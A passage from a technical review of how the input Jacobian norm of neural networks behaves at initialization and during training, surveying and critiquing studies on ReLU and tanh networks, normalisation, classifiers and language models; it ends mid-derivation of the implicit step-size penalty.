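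In a ReLU network without biases, changing $s$ only rescales the output, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies its activations by that constant without changing which neurons are active. Two 20-layer networks built from the same random draw, with $s=2.2$ and $s=1.8$, have input Jacobian norms that differ by more than a factor of seven but assign every image to the same class.

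The calculation assumes that each neuron is on or off with equal probability, independently of the weights. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* adopts this as an approximation for very wide networks and checks it in 1,000 random networks with 30 layers of 100 neurons. Sampled neurons were on about half the time, with no visible correlation between them. The assumption is strictly false, because the weights determine which neurons are on, but the mean is still correct. Flipping the signs of all of a neuron's incoming weights switches it between on and off without changing the squared length of its row in $WJ$. Both versions are equally likely, so exactly half of the expected squared length remains at any width. The independence assumption does matter for the individual singular values.

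The squared norm at one random initialization can differ from the average over initializations. Chance variation in how many neurons are on adds about $1/n$ to its relative variance at each layer of $n$ neurons, so after 20 layers of 1,000 neurons the standard deviation is roughly 14% of the mean. The best baseline for a trained network is therefore the norm measured at that network's own starting weights, on the same inputs.

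### Ordered and chaotic networks

The average slope of ReLU is always one half, but the slope of tanh, an S-shaped activation function, falls toward zero as the pre-activation moves away from zero. The starting norm of a tanh network therefore depends on how large its pre-activations are. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, express the effect of one layer as

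$$\chi=s\;\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(z)^2\big],$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function and $z$ is a Gaussian pre-activation with the variance that the layers settle to. After $L$ layers of equal width, the mean squared singular value is $\chi^L$. For ReLU, $\chi=s/2$, in agreement with the calculation above.

When $\chi$ is below one, the network is in the ordered regime, where small differences between inputs shrink exponentially with depth, and so does the norm. When $\chi$ is above one, the network is in the chaotic regime, where small differences grow until two similar inputs have very different activations. The boundary, $\chi=1$, is often called the edge of chaos. For tanh, it is a curve in the plane of weight and bias variance, because larger biases push more neurons onto the flat parts of the function, and $s$ must then be larger to keep $\chi$ at one. Pennington and colleagues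 use two points on this curve, $s=1.05$ with a bias variance of 0.00002 and $s=2$ with a bias variance of 0.104. For ReLU, the boundary is at $s=2$ with no biases. The word "chaotic" fits ReLU networks less well, since a larger $s$ increases the distances between activations but not the angles between them.

A deep network in the ordered regime is almost insensitive to its input before training. A near-zero norm after training is therefore evidence of a collapse only if the starting norm was larger.

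### Why a mean of one leaves the singular values unequal

A mean squared singular value of one fixes the Frobenius norm but not the individual singular values, as the small network showed. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) introduced the term "dynamical isometry" for the stronger condition that as many singular values as possible stay close to a common constant, usually one.

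Random layers tend to spread out the singular values. As a simplification, suppose each layer multiplies the squared length of a perturbation by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The mean factor is one, but after 20 layers, a perturbation with ten increases and ten decreases has 6% of its original squared length, while one with 20 increases has about 3,300 times the original. The mean stays at one because a few very large values offset the many that shrink.

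Saxe and colleagues found this pattern when they multiplied Gaussian matrices of size 1,000. Most singular values of the product became tiny, and a few became very large. Orthogonal matrices preserve all lengths and angles, so every singular value of their product is one. Pennington and colleagues derived the singular values for nonlinear networks in the limit of infinite width. Their formulas give the following values for 20 layers of 1,000 neurons on the boundary between the regimes.

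| Network | Frobenius norm | Largest singular value | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, orthogonal weights | 31.6 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Linear, Gaussian weights | 31.6 | 7.5 | 48 |
| ReLU, orthogonal weights | 31.6 | 7.3 | 48 |
| ReLU, Gaussian weights | 31.6 | 10.4 | 24 |

For a Gaussian ReLU network of width $N$ and depth $L$, the participation ratio is $N/(2L+1)$, so it falls with depth while the norm stays the same. An effective rank of 24 in a trained network of this size would not show that training removed any directions. A ReLU network cannot be an isometry even with orthogonal weights, because switching off half the neurons in a layer removes some directions completely. In a tanh network with orthogonal weights, most neurons can stay on the nearly linear part of the tanh curve, so the singular values can stay close to one.

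Isometry affected training speed in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments. The networks had 200 layers and no residual connections or normalisation. All started with a mean squared singular value of one, but the most isometric tanh networks learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. *Optimization for deep learning* (2019), a survey, reports that researchers later extended the analysis to convolutional and recurrent networks, although it was not obvious at first how to define an orthogonal convolution.

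### Stability and criticality in recent theory

*On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* extends the result for $s=2$ beyond independent Gaussian weights. It proves that, as width grows at fixed depth, the spectral norm approaches that of the Gaussian network for many other weight distributions with the same variance. The result also covers randomly pruned networks if the remaining weights are rescaled to restore the variance. Removing 90% of the weights at random cuts $s$ from 2 to 0.2, and multiplying the rest by 3.16 restores it. Keeping the largest 10% by magnitude instead preserves about 44% of the variance, so a factor of about 1.5 restores $s$.

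The theorem also allows weak correlations between Gaussian weights, below a threshold that shrinks faster than $n^{-3/2}$. In simulations with 256 neurons per layer, correlations of up to about 0.00006 made little difference to the norm through 40 layers. The proofs cover only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. The paper also misstates the earlier result it builds on. In Pennington and colleagues' formula, the squared spectral norm at $s=2$ grows in proportion to depth, so the norm itself grows only as $\sqrt L$. This error does not affect the comparison between weight distributions.

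Combette and colleagues study smooth, bounded activation functions such as tanh and sine, taking width to infinity before depth. They focus on the end of the boundary curve where the biases are zero and, for these two functions, $s=1$. There the pre-activations shrink slowly from layer to layer, and the mean squared slope at layer $\ell$ is about $1-1/\ell$. These factors nearly cancel in a product:

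$$\prod_{\ell=2}^{L}\left(1-\frac1\ell\right)=\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{L-1}{L}=\frac1L .$$

The mean squared singular value therefore falls in proportion to $1/L$, even with orthogonal weights, so isometry fails at this point. Simulations of sine networks with 256 layers of 256 neurons matched the prediction. This result is consistent with the 2017 finding for tanh, which concerns nearby points on the boundary with small, non-zero biases, where the pre-activations settle to a constant size. It shows that being on the boundary prevents exponential decay but not slower decay. Combette and colleagues argue that such a network can still train well, because the matrix that governs learning in very wide networks can remain well behaved as the input Jacobian shrinks.

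### Residual connections and normalisation layers

The basic calculation leaves out parts found in most modern networks, such as residual connections. A residual connection adds a block's input back to its output, so the block computes $x+f(x)$ and has the Jacobian $I+B$, where $B$ is the Jacobian of $f$. If $f$ ends in a random weight matrix with mean zero, the cross terms average to zero. A block whose $f$ alone would multiply the expected squared norm by $b$ then multiplies it by $1+b$, so the expected squared norm cannot shrink, however small the weights are. With $b=1$, 20 blocks multiply the norm by about 1,000. Dividing the output of each $f$ by $\sqrt{20}$ lowers $b$ to 0.05, and the 20 blocks then multiply the norm by about 1.6.

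Layer normalisation shifts and rescales each layer's pre-activations to mean zero and variance one across its neurons. Doubling the weights also doubles the standard deviation that divides the pre-activations, so $s$ no longer affects the norm. In a wide network with layer normalisation before each ReLU, the normalised values have a mean square of one half after the ReLU, which gives the next pre-activations a variance of $s/2$. Normalisation divides the squared norm by this variance, cancelling the layer's factor of $s/2$. Every layer after the first therefore leaves the squared norm roughly unchanged, as it would without normalisation at $s=2$.

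Batch normalisation divides by each neuron's standard deviation across images instead. ReLU activations have a positive mean, which adds to their mean square but not to their variance across images. If the normalised pre-activations are Gaussian, that variance is $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}$, or 0.34, so each further layer multiplies the squared norm by about $0.5/0.34=1.47$. Over 20 layers without residual connections, the norm grows about 46-fold before any training. Measuring this baseline in evaluation mode requires running some batches through the network first, because a new network usually stores placeholder averages.

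Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, describe residual connections and normalisation layers as incomplete ways of controlling how an untrained network changes the similarity between inputs. They controlled this directly by scaling and shifting the activation functions. Their residual networks without normalisation layers trained on ImageNet about as fast as standard ones but generalised slightly worse. With a stronger optimiser, the team got similar results without residual connections. A network can therefore have a workable starting point without either method, but both change the baseline norm.

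### Reading capacity from the starting norm

In *XTinyU-Net*, Kimbowa, Heidari and colleagues (2026) use sensitivity before training to choose the size of a network. They build ten versions of the U-Net, a standard architecture for marking organs or tumours in medical images, by repeatedly halving the maximum number of channels, the convolutional counterpart of a layer's width. For each untrained version, they differentiate the sum of all outputs with respect to the pixels of a few unlabelled images and take the root mean square length of the gradients. Summing the outputs projects the Jacobian with a weight of 1 on every output, so the result can differ from the Frobenius norm.

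Sensitivity was similar across the wider versions and rose sharply among the narrowest ones. After training, segmentation accuracy was also stable over a broad range of widths and then dropped. Kimbowa and colleagues read the rise in sensitivity as a sign of insufficient capacity and select the smallest version before the sharp rise. They use "collapse" to mean a loss of accuracy, which here accompanies a high norm rather than a low one.

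They tested the selected networks on six data sets using Dice, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions. On breast ultrasound images, a network with about 20,000 parameters scored 90.6, compared with 89.9 for the standard network with 33 million. On brain tumours, a network with about 80,000 parameters scored 89.5, compared with 91.2 for the standard one. Small networks can clearly do well on these tasks, but there is weaker evidence that the sensitivity measure adapts their size to the data. The method chose the 20,000-parameter version for three data sets and the 80,000-parameter version, the neighbouring size, for the other three. The choice also moved between two neighbouring sizes on the one data set where they varied the random starting weights.

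The paper does not derive the rise in narrow networks, and the layer-by-layer calculation does not predict it. In a plain ReLU network, the hidden widths cancel from the expected squared norm of the logits, and narrowing the layers only makes the norm vary more between random draws of the weights. The rise may therefore come from other parts of the U-Net or from the choice of projection. A high starting norm in a different architecture does not necessarily mean that the network is too small.

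## Does training raise or lower the norm?

The claim that training collapses input sensitivity can rest on comparing a network before and after training, a trained network near its training data and away from it, or two trained networks. Only the before-and-after comparison tests the claim, and the other two can suggest a collapse even when training raised the norm. Suppose a network's norm is 1 everywhere before training, and afterward it is 5 at the training images and 20 between the classes. The trained network is a quarter as sensitive at its training images as it is between classes, yet training has made it five times as sensitive at those images. A second network whose norm rises from 1 to 3 during training ends up less sensitive than the first, but more sensitive than it was before training.

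Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. The largest norm on the training images was 756 for the network of width 10 and 106 for the network of width 40. Both norms were measured after training, so we cannot tell from them whether training raised or lowered either one.

### Before and after training

In 2023, Khromov and Singh followed the norm from initialization to the end of training. Their main experiment used MNIST1D, which has 4,000 training examples in ten classes. Each example is a list of 40 numbers. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on the cross-entropy loss and tracked two bounds on the Lipschitz constant, a lower bound (the largest spectral norm of the input Jacobian on the training examples) and an upper bound (the product of the layers' spectral norms). Averaged over four runs, both bounds rose during training.

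| Hidden neurons | Growth of the lower bound | Growth of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63-fold | 66-fold |
| 65,536 | 40-fold | 10-fold |

In the wider network, the largest Jacobian norm on the data grew four times as much as the product of the weight norms, so larger weights cannot explain the whole rise.

The size of the rise depends on how long training lasts. The networks with 256 neurons were trained for 83,000 epochs (passes through the training set), and Khromov and Singh list the largest norm for one of them as training progressed.

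| Epoch | Largest norm | Relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.369 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.336 | 3.6 |
| 5,000 | 7.974 | 21.6 |
| 10,000 | 9.928 | 26.9 |
| 50,000 | 19.390 | 52.5 |

The growth slows down, but the norm still nearly doubled between epochs 10,000 and 50,000. The paper describes the growth as seeming to saturate, but its fit to the later part of training has the norm growing as the number of epochs to the power 0.46, which increases without limit.

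The factor also depends on the starting weights. The starting norm of 0.369 is consistent with PyTorch's small default weights. For this network, which has an extra ReLU after its last layer, the layer-by-layer formula gives a typical Frobenius norm of 0.53 at $s=1/3$ and 3.2, six times as large, at $s=2$. If training from the larger weights still ended at the same norm, the norm would still rise, but about tenfold instead of 63-fold. The factor of 63 is therefore specific to this setup.

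A few steep points can set the maximum, so Khromov and Singh also tracked the mean spectral norm over the training examples. They fitted power laws to the later part of training in four settings.

| Network and data | Loss | Exponent, largest norm | Exponent, mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST1D | Cross-entropy | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Fully connected, MNIST1D | Squared error | 0.62 | 0.52 |
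| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 0.49 | 0.48 |

An exponent of 0.44 means that doubling the number of epochs multiplies the norm by about 1.36. The mean rose in all four settings, at nearly the same rate as the maximum in three of them. But the fits leave out early training, so on their own they don't rule out an early fall larger than the later rise.

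Another of their experiments makes such a fall unlikely, at least in deeper networks. They trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST1D. From two layers upward, the mean norm before training fell with the number of layers $L$ roughly as $L^{-2.84}$ (the formula with $s=1/3$ predicts an exponent of about −2.9). After training, the mean norm rose roughly as $L^{1.19}$. From two layers to five, the starting mean therefore falls by a factor of about 13 and the final mean rises by a factor of about 3, so the ratio of final to starting mean is about 40 times larger at five layers. If training lowered the mean at five layers, it must have lowered it by a factor of more than about 40 at two layers.

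Cross-entropy pushes a classifier's logits ever larger, which could by itself raise the norm. Squared error doesn't, because its targets are fixed at 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The norm still rose with squared error and ended only marginally lower than with cross-entropy.

For ResNet50, Khromov and Singh measured the norm before training and at ten points during the 90 epochs, using the same ImageNet images each time. Based on their fitted rates, both the largest and the mean norm rose about 22% over the last 30 epochs, while the product bound grew about twentyfold. They also tracked a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, and list it among the larger models that confirm the trend. Their evidence is weakest for this model because they ran it only once, on 50,000 images, and did not report a factor or rate of growth.

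Two surveys from 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describe how Lipschitz continuity changes during training as an open problem. Both discuss a 2025 model by Luo and colleagues that uses stochastic differential equations to predict changes in the bound based on the layers' spectral norms. As the ResNet50 figures show, even a perfect prediction of that bound would reveal little about sensitivity near the data.

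### Why logits and probabilities can disagree

All of Khromov and Singh's growth figures are for outputs before softmax. The same training run can raise the norm of the logits and lower the norm of the probabilities, and the small network from the first section is enough to show how. Let $m$ be the first logit minus the second. The probability of class 1 is $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $p(1-p)$. The probability of class 2 changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so

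$$\|J^{\text{prob}}\|_F=\sqrt2\;p(1-p)\,\|\nabla m\| .$$

At the input $(1,2)$, the gradient of $m$ is $(2,0)$. Multiplying the output weights by a constant multiplies this gradient by the same constant, but it also moves $p$ closer to 1, which shrinks $p(1-p)$.

| Output weights multiplied by | Logit norm | Probability of class 1 | Probability norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.731 | 0.278 |
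| 1 | 2.45 | 0.881 | 0.297 |
| 2 | 4.90 | 0.982 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 9.80 | 0.9997 | 0.004 |

Doubling the original weights doubles the logit norm and cuts the probability norm to a third, without changing the network's decision on any input. Whether sensitivity appears to rise or fall therefore depends on which norm is measured.

Whether the norm rises or falls also depends on the input. At $(1,-1)$ both logits are 2, so $p$ is one half at any scale of the output weights. Doubling those weights raises the probability norm at this input from 0.5 to 1. The average norm over inputs that are mostly classified with confidence could therefore fall while the maximum, which comes from inputs near the class boundary, rises.

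With more classes the effect can be much larger. Novak and colleagues derive an approximation for $n$ classes in which the correct class has probability $p$ and the others share the rest equally:

$$\|J^{\text{prob}}\|_F\approx\sqrt M\;\frac{1-p}{n-1}\sqrt{n^2p^2+n-2} .$$

Here $M$ is the mean squared length of a single logit's gradient. The formula assumes that these gradients have similar lengths and leaves out any overlap between their directions. For ten classes, the factor multiplying $\sqrt M$ is 0.3 when all classes are equally likely, as they roughly are before training with small weights. It falls to 0.0114 at 99% confidence and 0.00115 at 99.9%. To keep the probability norm at its starting value, the logit gradients would have to grow 26-fold on an input with 99% confidence and 260-fold on one with 99.9%. If they grew 63-fold on both inputs, the probability norm would end above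 its starting value at 99% confidence and below it at 99.9%.

Khromov and Singh applied softmax to a network trained with cross-entropy and found a much smaller Lipschitz bound. However, they compared two outputs of one network, and softmax also shrinks the norm of an untrained network. If that network gives ten classes equal probability, softmax shrinks the norm by at least a factor of ten. Showing that training lowers the probability norm requires measuring that norm before and after training.

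### Near the training data and away from it

Novak and colleagues (2018) trained 128 ReLU networks, each with 20 layers of 200 neurons, on MNIST until they classified every training image correctly. They measured the Frobenius norm of the input Jacobian of each network's output probabilities along three kinds of ellipse, and averaged the results across networks. The first kind passed through three training images of different digits, and the second through three of the same digit. To draw these, they placed the three images at the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane, drew the circle through the corners and mapped it back into the input space. The third kind was a random ellipse whose points were about as far from the origin as real images but almost certainly resembled none of them.

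The norm was roughly constant along the random ellipses. Along the ellipses through three training images, it dropped sharply near each image and rose between them, where the inputs are blends of the three. It was higher between images of different digits than between images of the same digit.

This is good evidence that these trained networks respond less to small changes near their training data. It doesn't show that the norm fell from its value at initialization, because every ellipse was measured on networks that had finished training. The random ellipse can't replace a measurement of the untrained network, because it shows how the final weights behave far from the data, and training may have raised or lowered the norm there too. Novak and colleagues do compare one network before and after training, but they map the borders between its linear regions. After training, the training images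 lay in areas with fewer borders.

Even comparing the norm at different points in input space depends on whether it is measured on logits or probabilities. A network that classifies every training image correctly is usually very confident on those images and less confident between images of different digits. By the ten-class formula, going from 50% to 99.9% confidence lowers the probability norm more than 250-fold, even if the logits are equally sensitive throughout. Confidence alone could therefore produce the dips at training images. It could also explain the lower norm between images of the same digit, where the prediction need not change.

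Novak and colleagues also took a measurement that does not involve softmax. They counted how often neurons switched between linear pieces along the same ellipses, and found fewer switches near the training images. The logit Jacobian therefore changes less often there, but it is not necessarily small, since it can be constant and large between switches.

Khromov and Singh have a related result for logits, the outputs before softmax. They shifted CIFAR-10 training images by a distance of up to 0.5, in directions chosen to increase the loss, and recomputed the largest norm for six convolutional networks. It rose in three networks and fell in three, by less than 6% in each. Adding random noise to MNIST1D examples also made little difference. Neither result contradicts the dips on MNIST, because the maximum over a whole training set comes from the images where the network is steepest, and a dip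 around typical images would barely affect it. A direct test would measure the logit norm along the same ellipses before and after training.

### Language models

Several recent studies of language models describe a collapse or growth in sensitivity during training, but they measure quantities other than Jacobians. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computes exact Jacobians for four released models with roughly 2 to 14 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-14B, on 96 text prompts. These are derivatives of the last block's activations with respect to the middle block's, so they describe the second half of a trained model, not its response to the input embeddings. Without the same Jacobians from the start of training, they can't show whether training raised or lowered their norms.

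*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal et al., 2025) follows two families of models, OLMo and Pythia, through training and reports a "rapid representational collapse" in the earliest phase. It measures an effective rank of the activations and how quickly the eigenvalues of their covariance decay. These measures describe how activations for many different texts spread out, whereas the input Jacobian describes how the activations for one text respond to a small change in it. Activations that lie close to a few directions can still move far along them when the input changes slightly.

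*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports collapse in untrained models, not trained ones. The paper reduces the activations for each document to two numbers. The first is the distance between the document's average activation and that of other documents, relative to the spread within the document. The second is the participation ratio of that spread. The paper compares eight trained models with 156 untrained ones, made by replacing the weights inside the trained models' blocks with random numbers. With small random weights, most untrained models drifted layer by layer toward a state in which a document's tokens differ along only a few directions. With large random weights, most drifted toward noise, where documents are hard to tell apart. All eight trained models settled between these two states.

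Neither number measures changes in the norm. If all activations shrank a hundredfold, the input-to-hidden Jacobian would also shrink a hundredfold, but both numbers would stay the same. The paper also finds that training Pythia-1.4B makes the flow through the layers "contracting", meaning that documents with different values of the two numbers move toward similar values. This contraction does not mean that the model stops responding to its tokens.

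*MSign* (2026), which proposes an optimiser to prevent unstable training runs, argues that sensitivity rises. It starts from the stable rank of a weight matrix, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. If the Frobenius norm stays fixed while the stable rank falls from 100 to 25, the spectral norm must double. *MSign* concludes from this that the Jacobian norms of individual layers tend to grow as stable ranks fall. This follows directly for a single linear layer, whose Jacobian is its weight matrix. For a block of two layers with an activation function in between, the argument gives only an upper bound, which can rise while the norm does not. The argument also covers only one layer at a time, and the response of a whole model depends on how its layers combine.

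These studies leave open whether training raises or lowers the input Jacobian norm of a language model. One could test this directly with saved checkpoints of Pythia, which both Li and colleagues and Song and colleagues used. The test would estimate the logit norm by random projection on the same texts at every checkpoint, including the one before the first training step, and measure disturbances relative to each checkpoint's embedding length.

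### Cases of real collapse

Input sensitivity can fall to zero if training switches off all of a network's outputs. The fully connected networks in Khromov and Singh's experiments had a ReLU after the last layer, which most classifiers don't have. With squared-error loss, nine of the ten targets for each example are zero, and training can push an output's pre-activation below zero, which switches the output off. If this happens to all ten outputs on every training example, the Jacobian and the weight gradients are zero at all of those examples, so gradient descent can't switch the outputs back on. Khromov and Singh found that some networks produced all-zero outputs in this way. For the squared-error experiments, they switched to a leaky ReLU, which has a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs, so gradients can still pass through it.

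A network can also become flat because there is nothing to learn. If the labels are random and the network is too small to memorise them, it does best by giving every input the same output, and a constant function has a Jacobian of zero. Khromov and Singh tested this by shuffling between 0% and 100% of the labels in CIFAR-10. As they shuffled more labels, the largest norm first rose, which they attribute to memorisation, and then fell. The fall is relative to networks trained on cleaner labels, so it shows a tendency toward a flat function but not necessarily a norm below its value at initialisation.

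Saturated activation functions are a third way the norm can become small. Matzakos studies neural ODEs, in which a network computes the rate of change of a system's state, and proves a bound on that network's Jacobian. If every neuron in $q$ of the hidden layers has an activation slope of at most $\delta$ throughout some region, then for tanh the Jacobian's spectral norm in that region is at most $\delta^q$ times the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms. The slope of tanh at a pre-activation of 3 is about 0.01, so two layers with all pre-activations at least that far from zero reduce the bound by a factor of about 10,000.

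Larger weights do not make up for the small slope of saturated tanh units. If a tanh layer's pre-activations are all 3, doubling its weights and biases doubles the weight matrix's factor in the Jacobian product, but it also moves the pre-activations to 6, where the slope is about 400 times smaller. In a ReLU network, the same doubling would double the norm. Growing weights can therefore make a ReLU network more sensitive to its input but leave a saturated tanh network almost unresponsive.

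The condition is hard to meet, because a single neuron near the steep part of its curve is enough to bring the layer's factor back toward one. Matzakos also assumes saturation and does not show that training produces it. Experiments on a model of a nerve cell motivated the work. In all three regimes tested, neural ODEs with tanh failed to reproduce the cell's oscillations. Replacing tanh with SiLU, which does not flatten out for large positive inputs, fixed the problem every time. Saturation may plausibly explain the failure, but confirming this would require tracking the slopes and the Jacobian norm as those networks trained.

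## What pushes the norm up and down during training

Nearly every training run includes some factors that raise the norm and others that lower it. In Khromov and Singh's experiments, the factors that raise it were stronger, so the norms rose. The balance depends on the loss function, the step size, the weight decay and the length of training, so a result from one set-up may not hold in another.

### Fitting the labels takes slope

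Suppose a trained classifier's logit vectors at two inputs differ by 20 and the inputs are 5 apart. On the straight line between the inputs, each small step $dx$ changes the logits by $J\,dx$, whose length is at most the spectral norm times the length of the step. Adding up the steps gives

$$20\;\le\;5\,\max_{\text{line}}\|J\|_2 ,$$

so the spectral norm is at least 4 somewhere on the line. If it was below 4 along the whole line before training, training must have raised it.

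The steep stretch can be anywhere on the line, so the argument sets no minimum for the norm at the training examples. Close pairs with different labels require the steepest slopes, because halving the distance between two examples doubles the required slope. Shuffling labels creates such pairs, which fits the rise in the norm that Khromov and Singh saw when they shuffled a small share of the labels.

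Fitting the training data can force the norm up, as a one-dimensional example shows. In *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) trained a large ReLU network to fit ten points on a parabola. The network's output was close to zero everywhere before training, and afterwards it followed nearly the shortest curve through the points. If the points are evenly spaced on $y=x^2$ between $-1$ and $1$, every curve through them has a mean squared slope of at least 1.32, the value for straight segments between neighbouring points. Training therefore had to raise the mean squared slope from almost zero to at least 1.32, and downward forces could only affect how far above that it ended.

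### Growing weights

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the margins of correctly classified examples grow. In the small network at $(1,2)$, multiplying both weight matrices by 1.1 raises the margin from 2 to 2.42 and lowers the loss from 0.127 to 0.085. It also raises the norm of the logit Jacobian by 21%, from 2.45 to 2.96.

The effect compounds with depth. In a ReLU network with $L$ weight matrices and no biases, multiplying every weight by $a$ multiplies the Jacobian by $a^L$. With 20 layers, weights that are 10% larger give a norm 6.7 times as large.

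The push toward larger margins weakens as the margins grow. With two classes, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This is $-0.12$ at a margin of 2 and $-0.0003$ at a margin of 8. Growth therefore slows but doesn't stop as long as the network classifies every training example correctly. Normalisation layers cancel the scale of the weights before them, so in networks with these layers, mainly the weights after the last one can raise the norm by growing.

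### Layers that line up

The norm can also grow without any change in the size of the weights. Suppose two layers each stretch one direction threefold and shrink the perpendicular direction to a tenth. If the first layer's stretched output lines up with the direction the second layer stretches, their product stretches it ninefold. If it lines up with the direction the second layer shrinks, their product multiplies every length by 0.3. Rotating one layer can therefore change the norm of the product by a factor of 30.

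Lowell and Kastner (2024), in *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment*, measured this effect in 368 networks with six layers of 512 neurons, trained on images, time series and sentences. They mainly studied sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Gradient descent with step size $h$ becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds $2/h$. In ordinary training the sharpness usually rises to about that value and stays there, a state called the edge of stability. Lowell and Kastner avoided this limit by using a solver that closely follows the path gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps.

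They then split the sensitivity of the outputs to the first layer's pre-activations into several factors. The product of the layers' squared spectral norms grew at most 3.93-fold in any run, while the alignment factor grew up to 28.97-fold. In terms of unsquared norms, these are factors of about 2 and 5.4. Unlike the input Jacobian, this measurement leaves out the first layer's weights and weights the outputs by the curvature of the loss. It is still good evidence that alignment can raise sensitivity more than growth in the individual layers' norms does.

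Lowell and Kastner's claim that alignment causes the edge of stability is less well supported. They calculated an upper bound on how sharp the loss could have become if alignment had not increased. That bound guarantees stability only for step sizes below 0.0006 with cross-entropy and 0.00003 with squared error, so it doesn't show that the networks would have been stable at a common step size such as 0.01.

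Peak alignment also grew with the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, doubling the number of examples raised it by about 40%. Lowell and Kastner suspect that more complicated class boundaries cause this, but they did not test it. The idea is plausible given the slope argument, because larger training sets contain closer pairs of examples with different labels.

*MSign* reports that neighbouring layers become more aligned in language-model training runs that fail. In a model with 5 million parameters, the stable rank of the early layers' weights dropped sharply around step 20,000, alignment rose, and the weight gradients began to explode. The run failed around step 30,000.

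The paper also offers a theorem. It defines the alignment of two neighbouring layers as the cosine of the angle between the direction that one layer amplifies most and the direction to which the next is most sensitive. If each of $L$ layer Jacobians has a spectral norm of at least $M$ and each neighbouring pair has an alignment of at least $a$, the theorem puts the norm of the whole product at $(aM)^L/a$ or more. The proof is valid for two layers but not for three. With three, the last layer must align with the direction that the first two together amplify most, and alignment with the middle layer alone does not ensure this. The product

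$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=0.05$$

is a counterexample. It has $M=1$ and $a=0.71$, so its norm should be at least 0.5.

The experiments support the mechanism better than the theorem does. The MSign optimiser periodically makes all the non-zero singular values of a weight matrix equal while preserving its Frobenius norm. This prevented failure in four models with up to 3 billion parameters. In the two smaller models, applying it only to the attention layers worked, but applying it only to the MLP layers did not. Concentrated attention weights therefore seem to be part of the cause of these failures. These results do not establish whether alignment raises the input Jacobian norm in healthy language-model runs.

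### Weight decay, noise and augmentation

Weight decay multiplies every weight by $1-h\lambda$ at each step, where $h$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. With $h=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, 10,000 steps of weight decay alone would shrink the weights to 61% of their size and the Jacobian of a 20-layer ReLU network by a factor of about 22,000. In practice, the gradient of the loss pushes the weights back up.

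The two forces balance at a finite margin. For one example with two classes in a bias-free ReLU network with weights $\theta$, the balance is at

$$L\,m\,(1-p)=\lambda\|\theta\|^2 ,$$

where $m$ is the margin. With five layers, $\lambda=0.0005$ and a squared weight norm of 100, the margin stops growing at about 6.5.

Dherin and colleagues found that stronger weight penalties lowered geometric complexity in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to the smaller product of the weight matrices. But a standard ResNet18 has batch normalisation, which cancels the scale of most of its weights, so another explanation may be needed. In a layer whose scale is cancelled, halving the weights doubles their gradient, so each step becomes four times as large relative to the weights. This strengthens the step-size effects described below.

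Noisy labels limit how large the gaps between logits can usefully become. If half the labels come from a random draw among ten classes, the best prediction gives the original class a probability of 0.55 and each other class 0.05. This requires a logit gap of 2.4, and a larger gap would raise the average loss. Label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability to other classes, has a similar effect. At a common strength of 0.1 with ten classes, the best gap is 4.5.

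These limits apply only if the network doesn't memorise the wrong labels. Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity fell as label noise increased, in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and in a fully connected network on MNIST. The norm Khromov and Singh measured rose at first instead, which memorisation could explain.

Noise on the inputs penalises the Jacobian directly. Adding noise of variance $e$ to each input coordinate changes the expected squared error to approximately

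$$\|f(x)-y\|^2+e\,\|J\|_F^2+e\,(f(x)-y)\cdot\Delta f(x),$$

where $y$ is the target and $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to each input coordinate. The last term disappears when the network fits the example, but the penalty on the norm remains.

Data augmentation has a narrower effect. Suppose training includes copies of each image shifted slightly to one side, and the shift changes the pixels by a vector $t$. Fitting the same label to both versions favours a small $Jt$, but the network can remain sensitive in all other directions.

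### How a finite step size acts as a penalty

Gradient descent with step size $h$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-h\nabla L$. Gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, takes a slightly different path because the gradient changes along the way. After time $h$ it reaches

$$\theta(h)=\theta-h\nabla L+\tfrac{h^2}{2}H\nabla L+\dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Gradient descent lacks the last term. Since $H\nabla L$ is half the gradient of $\|\nabla L\|^2$, adding a penalty to the loss makes up the difference:

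$$\tilde L=L+\tfrac h4\|\nabla L\|^2 .$$

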